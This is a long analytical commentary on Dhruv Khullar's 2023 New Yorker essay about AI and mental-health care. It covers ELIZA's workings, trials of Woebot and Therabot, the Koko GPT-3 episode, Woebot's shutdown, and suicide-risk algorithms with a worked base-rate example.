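# Dhruv Khullar's "Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness?" (The New Yorker, 2023)

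## Khullar's question, the therapist shortage and the example of ELIZA

Dhruv Khullar's *Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness?* is a New Yorker essay about computer programs designed to talk with people in distress or to identify patients in danger. The magazine published it online on 27 February 2023 and printed it in the 6 March issue as "Talking to Ourselves". Khullar is a physician and an associate professor of health policy and economics at Weill Cornell Medical College. He writes for the magazine about medicine, health care and politics.

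Khullar reports on two kinds of software. Chatbots hold conversations in ordinary language, and risk algorithms estimate from speech or records how likely a person is to come to harm. His main examples of chatbots are ChatGPT, which was not designed for therapy, and Woebot, an app based on cognitive behavioral therapy (C.B.T.), a structured treatment that aims to change patterns of thinking and behavior. Khullar asks, "Can artificial minds heal real ones?" He also asks what people might gain or lose by letting them try.

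Khullar never answers his title's question with a plain yes or no. He expects chatbots made for therapy will almost certainly arrive, and that they will reach people who now get no help. But treating mental illness takes imagination, insight and empathy, which he thinks A.I. can only pretend to have. He writes that language models will get better at interpreting and summarizing what people tell them, "but they won't listen, in any meaningful sense, and they won't care."

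These two claims are compatible. A program that cares about nobody might still relieve somebody's depression, and Khullar similarly says that an algorithm with no inner understanding of human beings might still identify real psychiatric problems. The hard question is how much of therapy's benefit depends on having someone on the other side of the conversation.

### Too few therapists

Khullar's case for trying machines starts with the shortage of mental-health care. More than half of the counties in the United States have no psychiatrist, he writes, and in a 2022 survey by the American Psychological Association, sixty per cent of mental-health practitioners had no openings for new patients. Roughly one American adult in five has a mental illness, and about one in twenty has a serious one, such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression. Suicide rates have fallen around the world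 since the 1990s, but the American rate has risen by about a third.

Universal health care has not solved the problem either. In 2016 the United Kingdom set a five-year goal of providing therapy to only one in four of the people who needed it, and missed it. In the United States, the Veterans Health Administration employs more than 20,000 mental-health professionals, but a veteran can still wait over a month for a routine appointment.

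The county figure is probably the least informative of these. It covers only psychiatrists, leaving out the psychologists, social workers and counselors who do much of the talking therapy. It also gives a county of a few thousand people the same weight as one of several million. The British and veterans' examples matter more because they bear on whether more money and hiring would be enough, but they don't settle the question. One British doctor whom Khullar quotes called the national effort "overwhelmed, under-resourced, and impersonal", and a lack of resources is as good a reason to spend more as it is to automate.

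Khullar attributes the shortage to the form of therapy itself, which usually means one therapist in a room with one patient. Software doesn't have that limit, and in 2021 digital mental-health startups raised more than five billion dollars in venture capital, over twice the sum for any other medical issue. For a person with no prospect of seeing a therapist, the alternative to a chatbot may be nothing. That doesn't make a bad chatbot worth using, just as a shortage of surgeons wouldn't justify using a bad surgical robot.

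Psychiatrists were already making this argument sixty years ago, when ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, appeared. Khullar opens his essay with ELIZA.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at M.I.T., wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s and named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to pass for a duchess. Users typed sentences on a typewriter connected to a large shared computer, which printed its replies on the same typewriter. The program produced these replies by following a script, a set of rules that anyone could replace. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian therapist, who lets the patient lead and often reflects the patient's words back.

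Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described the procedure so fully that people at other institutions built their own copies from it. The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up every word in a small dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary he had tried held about fifty. A keyword may have a numerical rank that gives it precedence over others in the same sentence. In "I know everybody laughed at me," both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If the program used the first, it would give a flat reply like "You say you know everybody laughed at you." Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he assumed that people who talk about everybody usually have somebody in mind, so the program replies "Who in particular are you thinking of".

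The chosen keyword leads to a list of decomposition rules. Each is a template that cuts a sentence into numbered pieces, if the sentence fits. Attached to each template are reassembly rules, which build a reply out of the pieces. Weizenbaum's own example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me." The template is

`(0 YOU 0 ME)`

where each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits, and it falls into four pieces: (1) "It seems that", (2) "you", (3) "hate", (4) "me". The reassembly rule is

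`(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)`

where the 3 means "put the third piece here". The first piece drops out, "hate" goes into the gap, and the typewriter prints "What makes you think I hate you".

The word "hate" doesn't matter, because any verb would fit the same slot in the template. So would a longer phrase, as in "It seems you hate and love me." A stricter template, `(0 YOU 1 ME)`, accepts exactly one word between "you" and "me", so it wouldn't match the longer sentence. When one template fails, the program tries the next on the list, and the last one always matches.

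The working script differs from this illustration because Weizenbaum had the program swap first- and second-person pronouns as it read. "You hate me" became "I hate you" before the program applied its rules, so the template in the printed script is `(0 I 0 YOU)`. That template has seven replies, the third of which is "What makes you think I…". The program uses them in order before repeating any, so a user who makes the same accusation twice gets a different reply the second time. If a sentence contains no keyword, the program can respond with "Please go on" or another remark that fits any input.

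In 2021 the researcher Jeff Shrager and an M.I.T. archivist found a printout of ELIZA's original code among Weizenbaum's papers. In December 2024 Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running on an emulator of the 1960s machine, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). Using the script from the 1966 paper, they reproduced Weizenbaum's published sample conversation except in two places, where the early version recovered from his papers lacked features that he added later.

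### Did ELIZA have a memory?

Khullar quotes the writer Brian Christian, who says that ELIZA created its therapeutic illusion despite having "no memory" and "no processing power", although the claim that it had no memory is wrong if taken literally.

In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum describes a mechanism called MEMORY. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program also turns the sentence into a possible future reply and stores it in a queue. Later, if the user types something without a keyword and a counter is in the right state, the program prints the oldest reply in the queue instead of a stock remark.

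The sample conversation shows the effect. A young woman types that her boyfriend made her come here. This is her first sentence containing "my", so the program stores it first in its queue. She then discusses her mother and her father, who is afraid of everybody. Asked what else comes to mind, she types "Bullies." The program has no rule for "bullies", so it prints the stored line, asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The reply takes only a stored sentence and a counter, but it looks like the therapist's best remark of the session because it seems to link a frightened father with a domineering boyfriend.

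Christian's phrase is still fair as a loose description, since ELIZA kept no picture of the user and drew no conclusions about her. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) warned readers that any continuity they had found in the sample dialogue was "entirely illusionary", except for that last reply. He also wrote there that a later version "now has memory", which suggests that he did not count the queue as much of a memory either. But the exception shows how little stored text a program needs before a reader begins to credit it with insight.

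### What the user supplies

Weizenbaum had a practical reason for making ELIZA a therapist. A program ordinarily needs facts about the world to talk about it, and ELIZA had none. The psychiatric interview, he noted, is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party may "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world." If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

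That assumption, which the speaker makes, accounts for most of ELIZA's apparent understanding. Weizenbaum argued that people who feel heard will defend the feeling by attributing knowledge, insight and reasoning to their partner. ELIZA's users did this with a program that replied from a list of templates, but only within limits. He explained in 1967 that he told new users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in the role of patient throughout. When they stepped out of it, the replies quickly deteriorated.

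Khullar writes that Weizenbaum "made Eliza as satire", and Weizenbaum's later words give this some support. In the introduction to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he says that the script allowed ELIZA to play, "I should really say parody", a Rogerian therapist. The historian Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him, reports that he called it a caricature.

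Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that these recollections mislead. In his view, Weizenbaum was building a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret what machines tell them, and DOCTOR was only the demonstration. The full title of the 1966 paper describes ELIZA as a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. In the paper, Weizenbaum proposes experiments such as gradually making the program worse to find when users stop believing that a human is typing. Shrager also points to an outline for a companion paper, signed by Weizenbaum, which opens with the problem of understanding and misunderstanding. Shrager admits that Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, which weakens this reading, though a group at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study conversation. Lane and colleagues, including Shrager, leave open whether Weizenbaum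 meant the program as A.I. or as "a bit of an anti-AI".

The two readings are partly about different things, because Weizenbaum kept the ELIZA program separate from its scripts, which existed in Welsh and German as well as English. "Parody" is a reasonable word for the DOCTOR script, but "research platform" is closer to what he wrote about ELIZA itself at the time. "Satire" is a stronger claim than either because it implies a target. Nothing in his 1966 and 1967 papers ridicules Rogerian therapists, and if he had a target, it was probably his own field. Shrager quotes a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum wrote that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time."

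### The secretary

The best-known story about ELIZA concerns Weizenbaum's secretary, and he told it twice. In his 1967 article, she has watched him work on the program for a long time and asks to try it. She knows it is a machine. After typing a few sentences, she turns to him and says, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He uses the anecdote there as evidence of how well the program maintains the illusion of understanding.

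By 1976, Weizenbaum saw the same event as a sign of delusion. In the introduction that Computers and People reprinted, he writes that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." He also recalls that when he suggested rigging the system so that he could examine overnight conversations, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts.

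"Delusional" seems too strong for either case. People want privacy for a diary without believing that the diary understands them. The secretary's request does show that, within minutes of starting, she was typing something personal to what she knew was a program. Khullar describes a similar experience with Woebot. He writes that he knew he was talking to a computer and in a way did not mind, because the app had become a means of examining his own thoughts. "I was talking to myself," he concludes, and the title of the article's print version echoes the line.

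### Colby's forecast and Parry

Khullar reports that doctors saw ELIZA as a potentially transformative tool. As evidence, he quotes three psychiatrists who predicted in 1966 that a computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour". The prediction comes from *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) and was almost certainly not about ELIZA.

Kenneth Colby was a Stanford psychiatrist who had his own computer programs. In the extracts printed in Computers and People, he and his co-authors say that "the program" needs further work before clinical use, and that building a human therapist's decision rules into it is a direction in which "we are attempting to move". This wording suggests that the program was their own. Their article came out in February 1966, only a month after Weizenbaum's. In 1967, Weizenbaum wrote that Colby was proposing to use conversational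 programs on real patients, and he distinguished this plan from his own work. The two men knew each other, and Weizenbaum had thanked Colby for advice in a 1963 paper, so ideas may well have passed between them. The mix-up is older than Khullar's article, since Weizenbaum's 1976 introduction presents the same passage as an example of what psychiatrists believed about DOCTOR.

The passage contains nearly all of Khullar's argument from scarcity. Mental hospitals are short of therapists, and a time-sharing computer can serve many patients at once. The human therapist still has a job, designing and running the system, and is no longer limited to one patient at a time.

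Colby's next well-known program, Parry, created a few years later, simulated a person with paranoid schizophrenia. Khullar says that its purpose was to train students before they met real patients. (Shrager puts more emphasis on Colby's interest in modeling paranoia itself.) According to The New Yorker, psychiatrists who read transcripts of therapy sessions often could not tell Parry from human patients. Khullar says that Parry passed the Turing test "in this narrow sense". Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether people can distinguish its conversation from a human being's.

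The test was indeed narrow, since the psychiatrists were judging whether a text sounded like a paranoid patient, not whether a program could treat one. Colby's choice of patient also helped him, much as the choice of a Rogerian therapist helped Weizenbaum. A reader who expects paranoia will attribute an evasive answer or a sudden change of subject to the illness, when the program may only have failed to follow the conversation. In 1972 the two programs held a session together, in which Parry complained about a bookie who had failed to pay and ELIZA asked what that suggested.

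### Weizenbaum turns against A.I.

Khullar's account moves quickly from ELIZA's popularity to Weizenbaum's alarm, but the change took longer in print. In 1967 Weizenbaum wrote mildly about therapy by computer, saying that it was not his field, that he did not intend to pursue it, and that the material might conceivably lead to something. He thought technical problems would hold up Colby's plan for a very long time. Shrager suspects that Weizenbaum was worried earlier, and cites a remark in the 1966 paper that the ease of creating an illusion of understanding holds "a certain danger".

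By 1976 Weizenbaum's complaint was no longer technical. He writes in the introduction in Computers and People that three reactions to ELIZA had shocked him: psychiatrists thought it could grow into nearly automatic therapy, users became attached to it, and educated people believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. The psychiatrists' reaction disturbed him because he had taken it for granted that helping someone cope with emotional problems requires sharing in the experience of those problems, largely through empathy. He asked what a psychiatrist willing to hand that over to "pure technique" could think he was doing when he treated a patient.

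Khullar writes that Weizenbaum doubted whether computers could simulate meaningful human interaction. Weizenbaum did, but his book's main claim is the moral one that computers ought not to do certain tasks, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them." A trial in which patients talked to a chatbot and recovered would be evidence against the view that computers cannot help, but it would not answer his moral objection. Khullar agrees with Weizenbaum that the machine does not care about the patient, but he also wants to know whether the patient gets better.

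## Chatbots that deliver therapy: how they work and how well

Researchers have measured several times whether patients get better using Woebot, the chatbot that Khullar examines most closely. Alison Darcy, a clinical research psychologist at Stanford, founded the company behind it in 2017. As a graduate student she had treated dozens of hospital patients with C.B.T., and many improved strikingly but relapsed after they went home. She told Khullar that C.B.T. works best in small doses repeated many times, and that no therapist can be on hand all day to provide them. By early 2023, according to The New Yorker, her company had about a hundred employees and had counselled nearly one and a half million people.

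### Inside a Woebot conversation

Woebot was a scripted chatbot, meaning that people wrote its replies in advance and software selected them. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes its structure as a decision tree. Users move through it by choosing suggested answers or typing, and at certain points the software interprets what they have typed to decide which branch comes next. What users type therefore affects which messages they see much more than how those messages are worded. ELIZA, by contrast, built many of its replies from the user's own words.

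In December 2022, Khullar joined five Woebot writers on Zoom as they read through a script for behavioral activation, a C.B.T. technique that encourages people who feel low to do small things they might enjoy. Catherine Oddy, one of the writers, read Woebot's part. Woebot asks the user about her energy levels. If she answers that she is exhausted, the software classes this as low energy, follows the matching branch and sends the sympathetic message the writers put there. Woebot then mentions research suggesting that even a small activity can be a first step to feeling better, and proposes an experiment. The user rates how much she expects to enjoy fixing a snack, fixes it, and then describes how much she liked it.

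The exercise helps mainly by having the user compare her prediction with the result, which doesn't require the program to understand the activity. People with low moods tend to expect little pleasure from doing things, so they do less and have fewer chances to find out that they were wrong. If the user enjoys the snack more than she predicted, her own experience gives her evidence against her pessimism.

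The writers spent much of the meeting on tone. One thought "pleasurable activities" sounded clinical and suggested "What's some stuff you like to do?" Another questioned a period, because user research had suggested that people find a period at the end of a text aggressive. The main attraction of a scripted chatbot is that a psychologist can read every sentence before any patient does. The drawback is that users say things the writers didn't expect. In Fitzpatrick and colleagues' trial, ten participants complained that Woebot failed to understand some responses or couldn't handle unexpected ones, and four got stuck in looping conversations. Woebot had warned participants on the first day that it was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person.

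### Maria and Khullar try it

Maria, a hospice nurse who lives near Milwaukee, had long struggled with anxiety and depression without seeking help. She doubted that an app could help, because her work had convinced her that healing requires human connection. After a difficult visit with a patient, she couldn't stop thinking about what she might have done differently and texted Woebot. It suggested that she might be ruminating, explained the term, asked whether that sounded right and offered a breathing technique. Before another visit, she felt sure something terrible would happen, and Woebot introduced her to the idea of catastrophic thinking. "It helped me name this thing that I do all the time," she told Khullar.

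Maria then started seeing a human therapist. Khullar presents this as a sign of how much the app helped her, and it probably is, though she had already resolved to look after her mental health when her daughter became depressed. It also complicates the argument from the scarcity of therapists, because an app that persuades people like Maria to seek therapy helps them but lengthens the wait to see a therapist.

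Khullar found Woebot "centering" and began messaging it in spare moments when he would once have scrolled through Twitter. When he wrote that he was anxious about work, Woebot replied with a question about whether the anxiety might be serving him in some way, then added that this might seem like an argument for staying anxious. Khullar replied, "What are you saying?" Woebot's answer was that he would first have to acknowledge why the anxiety might be helpful, and then decide to give it up anyway.

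This answer may have been scripted, though it looks like a nimble response to a puzzled patient. Khullar complains that he often had to choose between prewritten replies (once his only option was "Hehe"), so his question may have been one of them. Even if he typed it himself, a writer could easily have foreseen that people would be puzzled at that point and put the explanation next.

A later text from Woebot shows how much timing can add to a message's meaning. One of Khullar's patients had suddenly deteriorated, and Khullar had slept badly. Just before sunrise he found the text: "I'll be with you every step of the way." Woebot had no information about the patient. It routinely messaged users to start conversations, and this text happened to arrive on a morning when Khullar could read a great deal into it.

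### The student trial

Khullar cites two randomized trials of Woebot. In one, college students who used the app reported a 22 per cent reduction in depressive symptoms within a few weeks. This is almost certainly the 2017 trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, who don't state the result as a percentage.

Researchers testing the chatbot Woebot recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through social media aimed at an American university community. They randomly assigned 34 to two weeks of Woebot and 36 to a free e-book about depression in college students. On the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27, the Woebot group's average fell 22 per cent, from 14.30 to 11.14, while the e-book group's rose from 13.25 to 13.67.

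A fall in one group's scores is usually weak evidence that a treatment works, because people who volunteer for a study when they feel bad often feel better two weeks later anyway. This is less of a concern here because the e-book group didn't improve. The gap between the groups at the end is still the better measure. It was about two and a half points, which Fitzpatrick and colleagues call a moderate effect (d = 0.44, or a little under half a standard deviation). The average Woebot user still had moderate depression by the questionnaire's cutoffs, and Woebot did no better than the e-book on anxiety. Oddly, scores improved most on restlessness or slowed movement and hardly at all on feeling down or lacking energy, but the study was too small to draw much from any single question.

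Dropout is a more serious problem. In the e-book group, 31 per cent dropped out, compared with 9 per cent of Woebot users, so the researchers had to estimate the missing scores statistically. They also couldn't tell how many people had opened the e-book, though comments from 13 suggested they had read it. Participants knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms, and the researchers didn't follow up with them after the two weeks.

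Even if run perfectly, this trial could not have shown whether the conversation mattered, because the e-book contained no C.B.T. Woebot's advantage could have come from the C.B.T. lessons, and a plain website with the same exercises might have worked as well. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend an interactive online C.B.T. program as the next comparison. Fitzpatrick and colleagues disclose that Darcy, the second author, had a financial interest in the company, which also paid for the participants' rewards. Stanford collected the data on symptoms.

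### The substance-use trial

The other trial involved people who reported problems with alcohol, marijuana or other drugs. Khullar writes that people treated with Woebot reported using less, and that those who cut down also had better mental health. His description fits *A randomized controlled trial of a therapeutic relational agent* (Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues, 2021), but only the reported drop in use is a finding about Woebot's effect.

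In the summer of 2020, the researchers assigned 180 American adults to eight weeks of a version of Woebot adapted for substance use, or to a waiting list. Their main measure was "substance use occasions" over the past month, the number of days on which a person used each of ten substances, added together. Someone who drank and smoked cannabis on the same day scored two. The average was about 30 at the start and fell by 9.1 in the Woebot group and by 3.3 on the waiting list, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = .039).

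Mental health improved by similar amounts in both groups. Scores for depressive symptoms fell by 1.6 points with Woebot and by 1.7 without it, and the groups didn't differ significantly on anxiety, cravings or problems caused by substance use. Among all the participants who finished, including those on the waiting list, people who cut down more also tended to feel better. Khullar reports this correlation as better mental health. The correlation with depression was weak (r = .26), and the causation could run in either direction, since people whose mood lifts may find it easier to drink less.

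Khullar calls both studies company trials, which is a little unfair to this one. The National Institute on Drug Abuse was the main funder and Stanford researchers analyzed the data, although four of the nine authors worked for Woebot Health. The waiting list is a bigger weakness, because people who expect treatment in eight weeks may put off changing until then. In a trial published in 2024, the comparison group received educational material by email instead. According to CED Clinic's *A relational agent for treating substance use in adults*, a summary of that study, Woebot users again reduced their substance use significantly more than the comparison group. The trial recruited 258 people and analyzed 202, but its abstract doesn't give the size of the reduction.

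The most relevant comparison for Khullar's question is with a human therapist. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot reduced depression no less than a C.B.T. group led by a clinician. That would be an impressive result, but the reviewers add that the trial reported no significance testing. To show that one treatment is no worse than another, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a shortfall they would accept, then test whether the data rule out a larger one.

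Khullar uses the company's trials to suggest that some mental-health care may not require bonding with someone. The trials show that some people improve without a human on the other end, but those people may still have bonded with the chatbot. Several students praised Woebot's empathy or personality, and one hoped that they could be "friends forever". In the substance-use trial, participants rated their bond with Woebot higher than their agreement with it on the goals or tasks of treatment.

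The same is true of Wysa, a similar app that delivers C.B.T. and lets people type freely. Woebot's researchers cite a 2022 study of Wysa, along with one of their own, as evidence that users can form bonds with chatbots comparable to those between patients and human therapists. But forming a bond doesn't mean a user has recovered, so a study of bonds can't replace a trial that measures symptoms.

### ChatGPT and Koko

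A large language model writes each reply after the user types something, by predicting one word after another. This lets it respond to things that no writer anticipated, but it also means that psychologists can't review its answers in advance.

Khullar asked ChatGPT for help with the stress of being a doctor and a father, and told it to impersonate various authorities. As Freud, it attributed stress to repressed emotions, and as B. F. Skinner, to environmental factors. As a close friend, it told him to be kind to himself. "It all seemed like decent advice," he writes. It was also generic, like the advice in an introductory textbook or on a greeting card. None of the replies he quotes asks him a question, whereas Woebot, a far cruder program, kept asking about his anxiety and gave him something to work out. A different prompt might well have produced a better session, so his test doesn't show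 what ChatGPT could do even then. But much of therapy is helping patients reach their own conclusions, and a chatbot that always has an answer ready may get in the way.

Koko is an online network whose users send one another messages of support. In 2020, its co-founder Rob Morris demonstrated GPT-3, a precursor of ChatGPT, to Aaron Beck, a creator of C.B.T., and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Both thought the effort premature. In October 2022, with a better model, Koko began offering users a first draft of their messages by GPT-3, which they could edit, ignore or send unchanged. Recipients rated messages written with GPT-3 more highly than those written by people alone, and writing them took half the time.

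Morris withdrew the feature anyway. The messages were "good, even great," he told Khullar, but they didn't feel as though someone had taken time out of their day. This is hard to reconcile with the ratings, unless the value of such a message depends partly on whether the recipient believes a person made the effort to write it. Morris's other reason concerned the senders. Koko's research had found that writing supportive messages makes the writers feel better, so a tool that does the writing for them may also take away that benefit.

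The experiment caused a public dispute over consent in January 2023, the month before Khullar's essay appeared. The question of consent differed for the two people involved because the sender saw a draft and decided what to do with it, while the recipient got a finished message and depended on Koko to explain where it came from.

### Testing generated replies

Khullar expected developers to build language models specifically for therapy, and Woebot's makers were already moving in that direction. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, describes a trial they ran in October 2023. For two weeks, 81 adults used a version of Woebot with generated replies, while 79 used one that followed the usual rules.

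Software screened every message between the participants and the language model. It first checked each user's message for signs that the user might harm someone, and a message that raised concern never reached the model. A second check caught gibberish, unrelated questions and attempts to override the instructions. The model then received the user's words with a set of rules, such as not to diagnose or give medical advice. Filters checked its answer for harmful content, faulty formatting and banned words before the user saw it. The design is meant to keep some of the control of a script while letting the model choose the words.

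The staff later reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules they had set, but there were four they didn't like. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they were "hungover", and suggested that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories."

Satisfaction and bond scores were nearly identical in the two groups. The generative version was better at describing users' problems back to them. In 98 per cent of cases, users confirmed that it had understood, compared with 69 per cent for the scripted version. Many people apparently couldn't tell which version they had. Two thirds of the generative group guessed correctly, but only one third of the scripted group did. If those were the only two possible answers, about two thirds of each group thought they were talking to generative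 A.I., so their guesses were unrelated to the version they had.

The trial suggests only that a heavily restricted language model could replace parts of a script for two weeks without upsetting users. It was too small to establish differences between the versions. The paper reports no results for depression or anxiety, and people can be satisfied with a treatment that doesn't help them. Woebot Health paid for the study and employed all of its authors.

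Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth measured symptoms in their trial of Therabot, a chatbot that generates its replies, published in NEJM AI in March 2025. An Associated Press article in Fortune (2025) calls it the first known randomized trial of its kind. After eight weeks, Therabot's users had meaningfully lower symptoms than people who hadn't used it, and they rated it as similar to a therapist, according to the extract in Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*.

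The Therabot trial is better evidence that generated conversation can help than anything Khullar had in 2023. But it compared people who used the chatbot with people who didn't, so it can't show how Therabot would do against a therapist, or even against a good scripted app. A human also monitored every interaction and intervened when a reply was harmful or not based on evidence. This was a sensible way to protect the participants, but it means the trial can't show how well Therabot would work unsupervised. Constant supervision would also take up some of the human time that the software is meant to save.

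### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health shut down its app on 30 June 2025. It had told users by email in April, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). In 2021, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (F.D.A.) had granted the company's product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up a review but isn't permission to sell a treatment.

Darcy told Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, that the app shut down because meeting the F.D.A.'s requirements for marketing authorization was costly and difficult. The requirements were already a problem before the company tried to add generative A.I. It then faced another, because the agency had issued no guidance on how developers should test products based on language models. In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), she says that A.I. is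 moving faster than the F.D.A. can regulate it.

This is a founder's account of her own company's failure, and founders seldom blame the product. Still, her account is consistent with how the technology works. A regulator can read a whole script, but nobody can list everything a language model might say, so the agency would have to judge the filters and the testing instead. It is harder to blame the F.D.A. for the expense. The student trial had 70 participants, lasted two weeks and compared Woebot with an e-book. Anyone deciding whether to approve a treatment for depression would want larger and longer trials against stronger alternatives, and those are expensive no matter who requires them.

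Scripted systems have continued since Woebot ended. In *Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one built on dialogue trees as an addition to ordinary treatment for alcohol use disorder. Darcy kept a team of nine working on a new product, which she intends to keep outside the F.D.A.'s jurisdiction.

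## Algorithms that flag who is at risk or how therapy is going

Much of Khullar's essay is about software that estimates who is in danger or scores therapy sessions. These programs don't talk to patients or treat them, so their value depends on whether someone reads the output and does something useful with it.

### From suicide notes to recorded speech

The psychologist Edwin Shneidman gave John Pestian, a computer scientist at Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center, hundreds of suicide notes that families had shared, and Pestian kept adding to the collection. The notes date from 1950 to 2011, and volunteers from online suicide support communities reviewed them, according to Cincinnati Children's page *Clairity App*. Pestian noticed that the most common statements were practical instructions, such as a warning that the car was almost out of gas. He and his colleagues trained a language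 model on the notes and tested whether it could recognize suicidal thinking in other statements.

Pestian then studied recordings of emergency-room patients. The New Yorker reports that people with suicidal thoughts sighed more and laughed less than others. They also paused longer and shortened their vowels, which made their words harder to understand.

Pestian's team enrolled 379 people at two academic medical centers and a rural community hospital between October 2013 and March 2015, for a trial that Khullar calls the largest of its kind. Some were suicidal, some had a mental illness but were not suicidal, and the rest were neither suicidal nor mentally ill. Each answered five open questions, such as "Do you have hope?" and "Are you angry?" Software used their words and the sound of their voices to sort them into the three groups with up to 85 per cent accuracy, according to the abstract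 reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Machine Learning Automatically Identifies Suicidal Behavior Using Patient’s Own Words*.

Khullar rightly describes this as agreement with human caregivers about 85 per cent of the time. The suicidal participants were already in an emergency department or psychiatric unit because of their risk, so the software was reproducing a judgment clinicians had already made rather than predicting who would come to harm later. The trial's registration, in Veeva's *Suicidal Thought and Biological Markers*, gives its purpose as predicting repeated suicide attempts, which is a harder and more useful task.

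The hospital's press release led with a higher figure, 93 per cent. This probably comes from the "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.93 that *A Feasibility Study Using a Machine Learning Suicide Risk Prediction Model* (Cohen, Wright-Berryman and colleagues, 2020) reports for the same trial. An AUC of 0.93 means that if you picked one suicidal participant and one with no mental illness at random, the software would give the suicidal person the higher score 93 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the software classified 93 per cent of people correctly. These two groups are also easy to tell apart, and clinicians more often need help judging whether patients who are plainly unwell are suicidal. When the software used sound alone to distinguish suicidal adolescents from other mentally ill adolescents, the AUC was only 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

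### The student in Ben Crotte's office

Pestian's team built the algorithm into SAM, an app for school therapists, and tested it in Cincinnati public schools. Ben Crotte, one of the first therapists to try it, told students that the app would record their conversation and compare their words with other people's. One student, a high-school freshman with severe anxiety, questioned whether she wanted to keep living. If Crotte thought she was actively suicidal, he had to inform a supervisor, who might recommend hospitalization. After talking with her further, he decided that she wasn't in immediate danger, but SAM rated her as high risk.

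SAM and Crotte may both have been right. SAM compared her language with that of suicidal patients, and she had been talking about not wanting to live. Crotte was judging whether she would act on it soon, and he knew she had no history of hurting herself, no specific plans and a supportive family. He told Khullar anyone who had just met her would have been pretty worried.

Khullar asked what might have happened if Crotte had been less experienced or had known the student less well. Crotte said he would have hesitated to let her leave his office and would have worried about liability. That seems reasonable, because if a therapist overrules a warning and the student is then hurt, there is a record of the warning. A therapist who sends a student to the hospital unnecessarily is much less likely to get into trouble. The flag can therefore change the decision even when the therapist has better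 information than the software. Khullar suggests that Pestian's model could help inexperienced or overbooked clinicians, but these clinicians are also the least able to overrule it.

In Crotte's case, the pressure was hypothetical. He says in the Cincinnati Enquirer's *Cincinnati schools are using an app to identify suicidal kids* that he recorded 15 to 20 students and did not get the app's results in real time. Pestian later told him that the app had identified two of them as high risk, but Crotte already knew they were. He wonders whether he would have felt "more pressured" to recommend hospitalization if he had seen the results during the sessions. His story is good evidence of what therapists fear from such a tool, but it doesn't show that SAM changed anyone's treatment.

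The company Clarigent Health developed SAM into an app later named Clairity. In a 2019 pilot, ten therapists recorded 267 sessions with 60 students. Cohen and colleagues, several of whom worked for Clarigent, used the recordings to test models trained on Pestian's earlier hospital studies. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.78, a decent result in a new setting. But the researchers classified students as at risk based on their answers to a questionnaire that asked about suicide and self-harm, so the software was using several minutes of speech to predict what the students had already disclosed on a form.

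Hamilton County's juvenile court had the same problem. Clairity assessed 222 young people there and rated a third of them at medium to high risk. Clarigent advised the court to give those young people a suicide questionnaire. "Why don't I just do that assessment at the beginning?" asked Deanna Nadermann, the court's director of behavioral health services. The best reason to use the app first would be that it catches people who hide their thoughts on questionnaires. Best Point, a nonprofit that used the app in around 80 schools, said it had identified children whom clinicians would not have suspected, but gave the newspaper no numbers. None of the school districts had data on whether the app worked. Two months after the investigation, Clarigent had vacated its office and taken down its website, as the newspaper reported in *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts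 down website* (2025).

### Why most alarms can be false

In an invented example, a school gives a fairly accurate test to all 1,000 of its students, 20 of whom are at risk. The test has 85 per cent sensitivity, so it flags 85 per cent of the students at risk, and 85 per cent specificity, so it clears 85 per cent of the others.

- Students flagged correctly: 20 × 0.85 = 17
- Students flagged wrongly: 980 × 0.15 = 147
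- Share of flags that are right: 17 ÷ (17 + 147), or about 10 per cent

The test also misses three students who are at risk. Most of the flags are wrong because there are 49 safe students for every one in danger, so even a modest error rate among the safe students produces a lot of false alarms. If 500 of the 1,000 were at risk, the same test would flag 425 correctly and 75 wrongly, and 85 per cent of its flags would be right. A result from a trial that deliberately recruits suicidal patients therefore doesn't carry over to a whole school. (Pestian's 85 per cent was neither sensitivity nor specificity, but the share of people put in the right one of three groups.)

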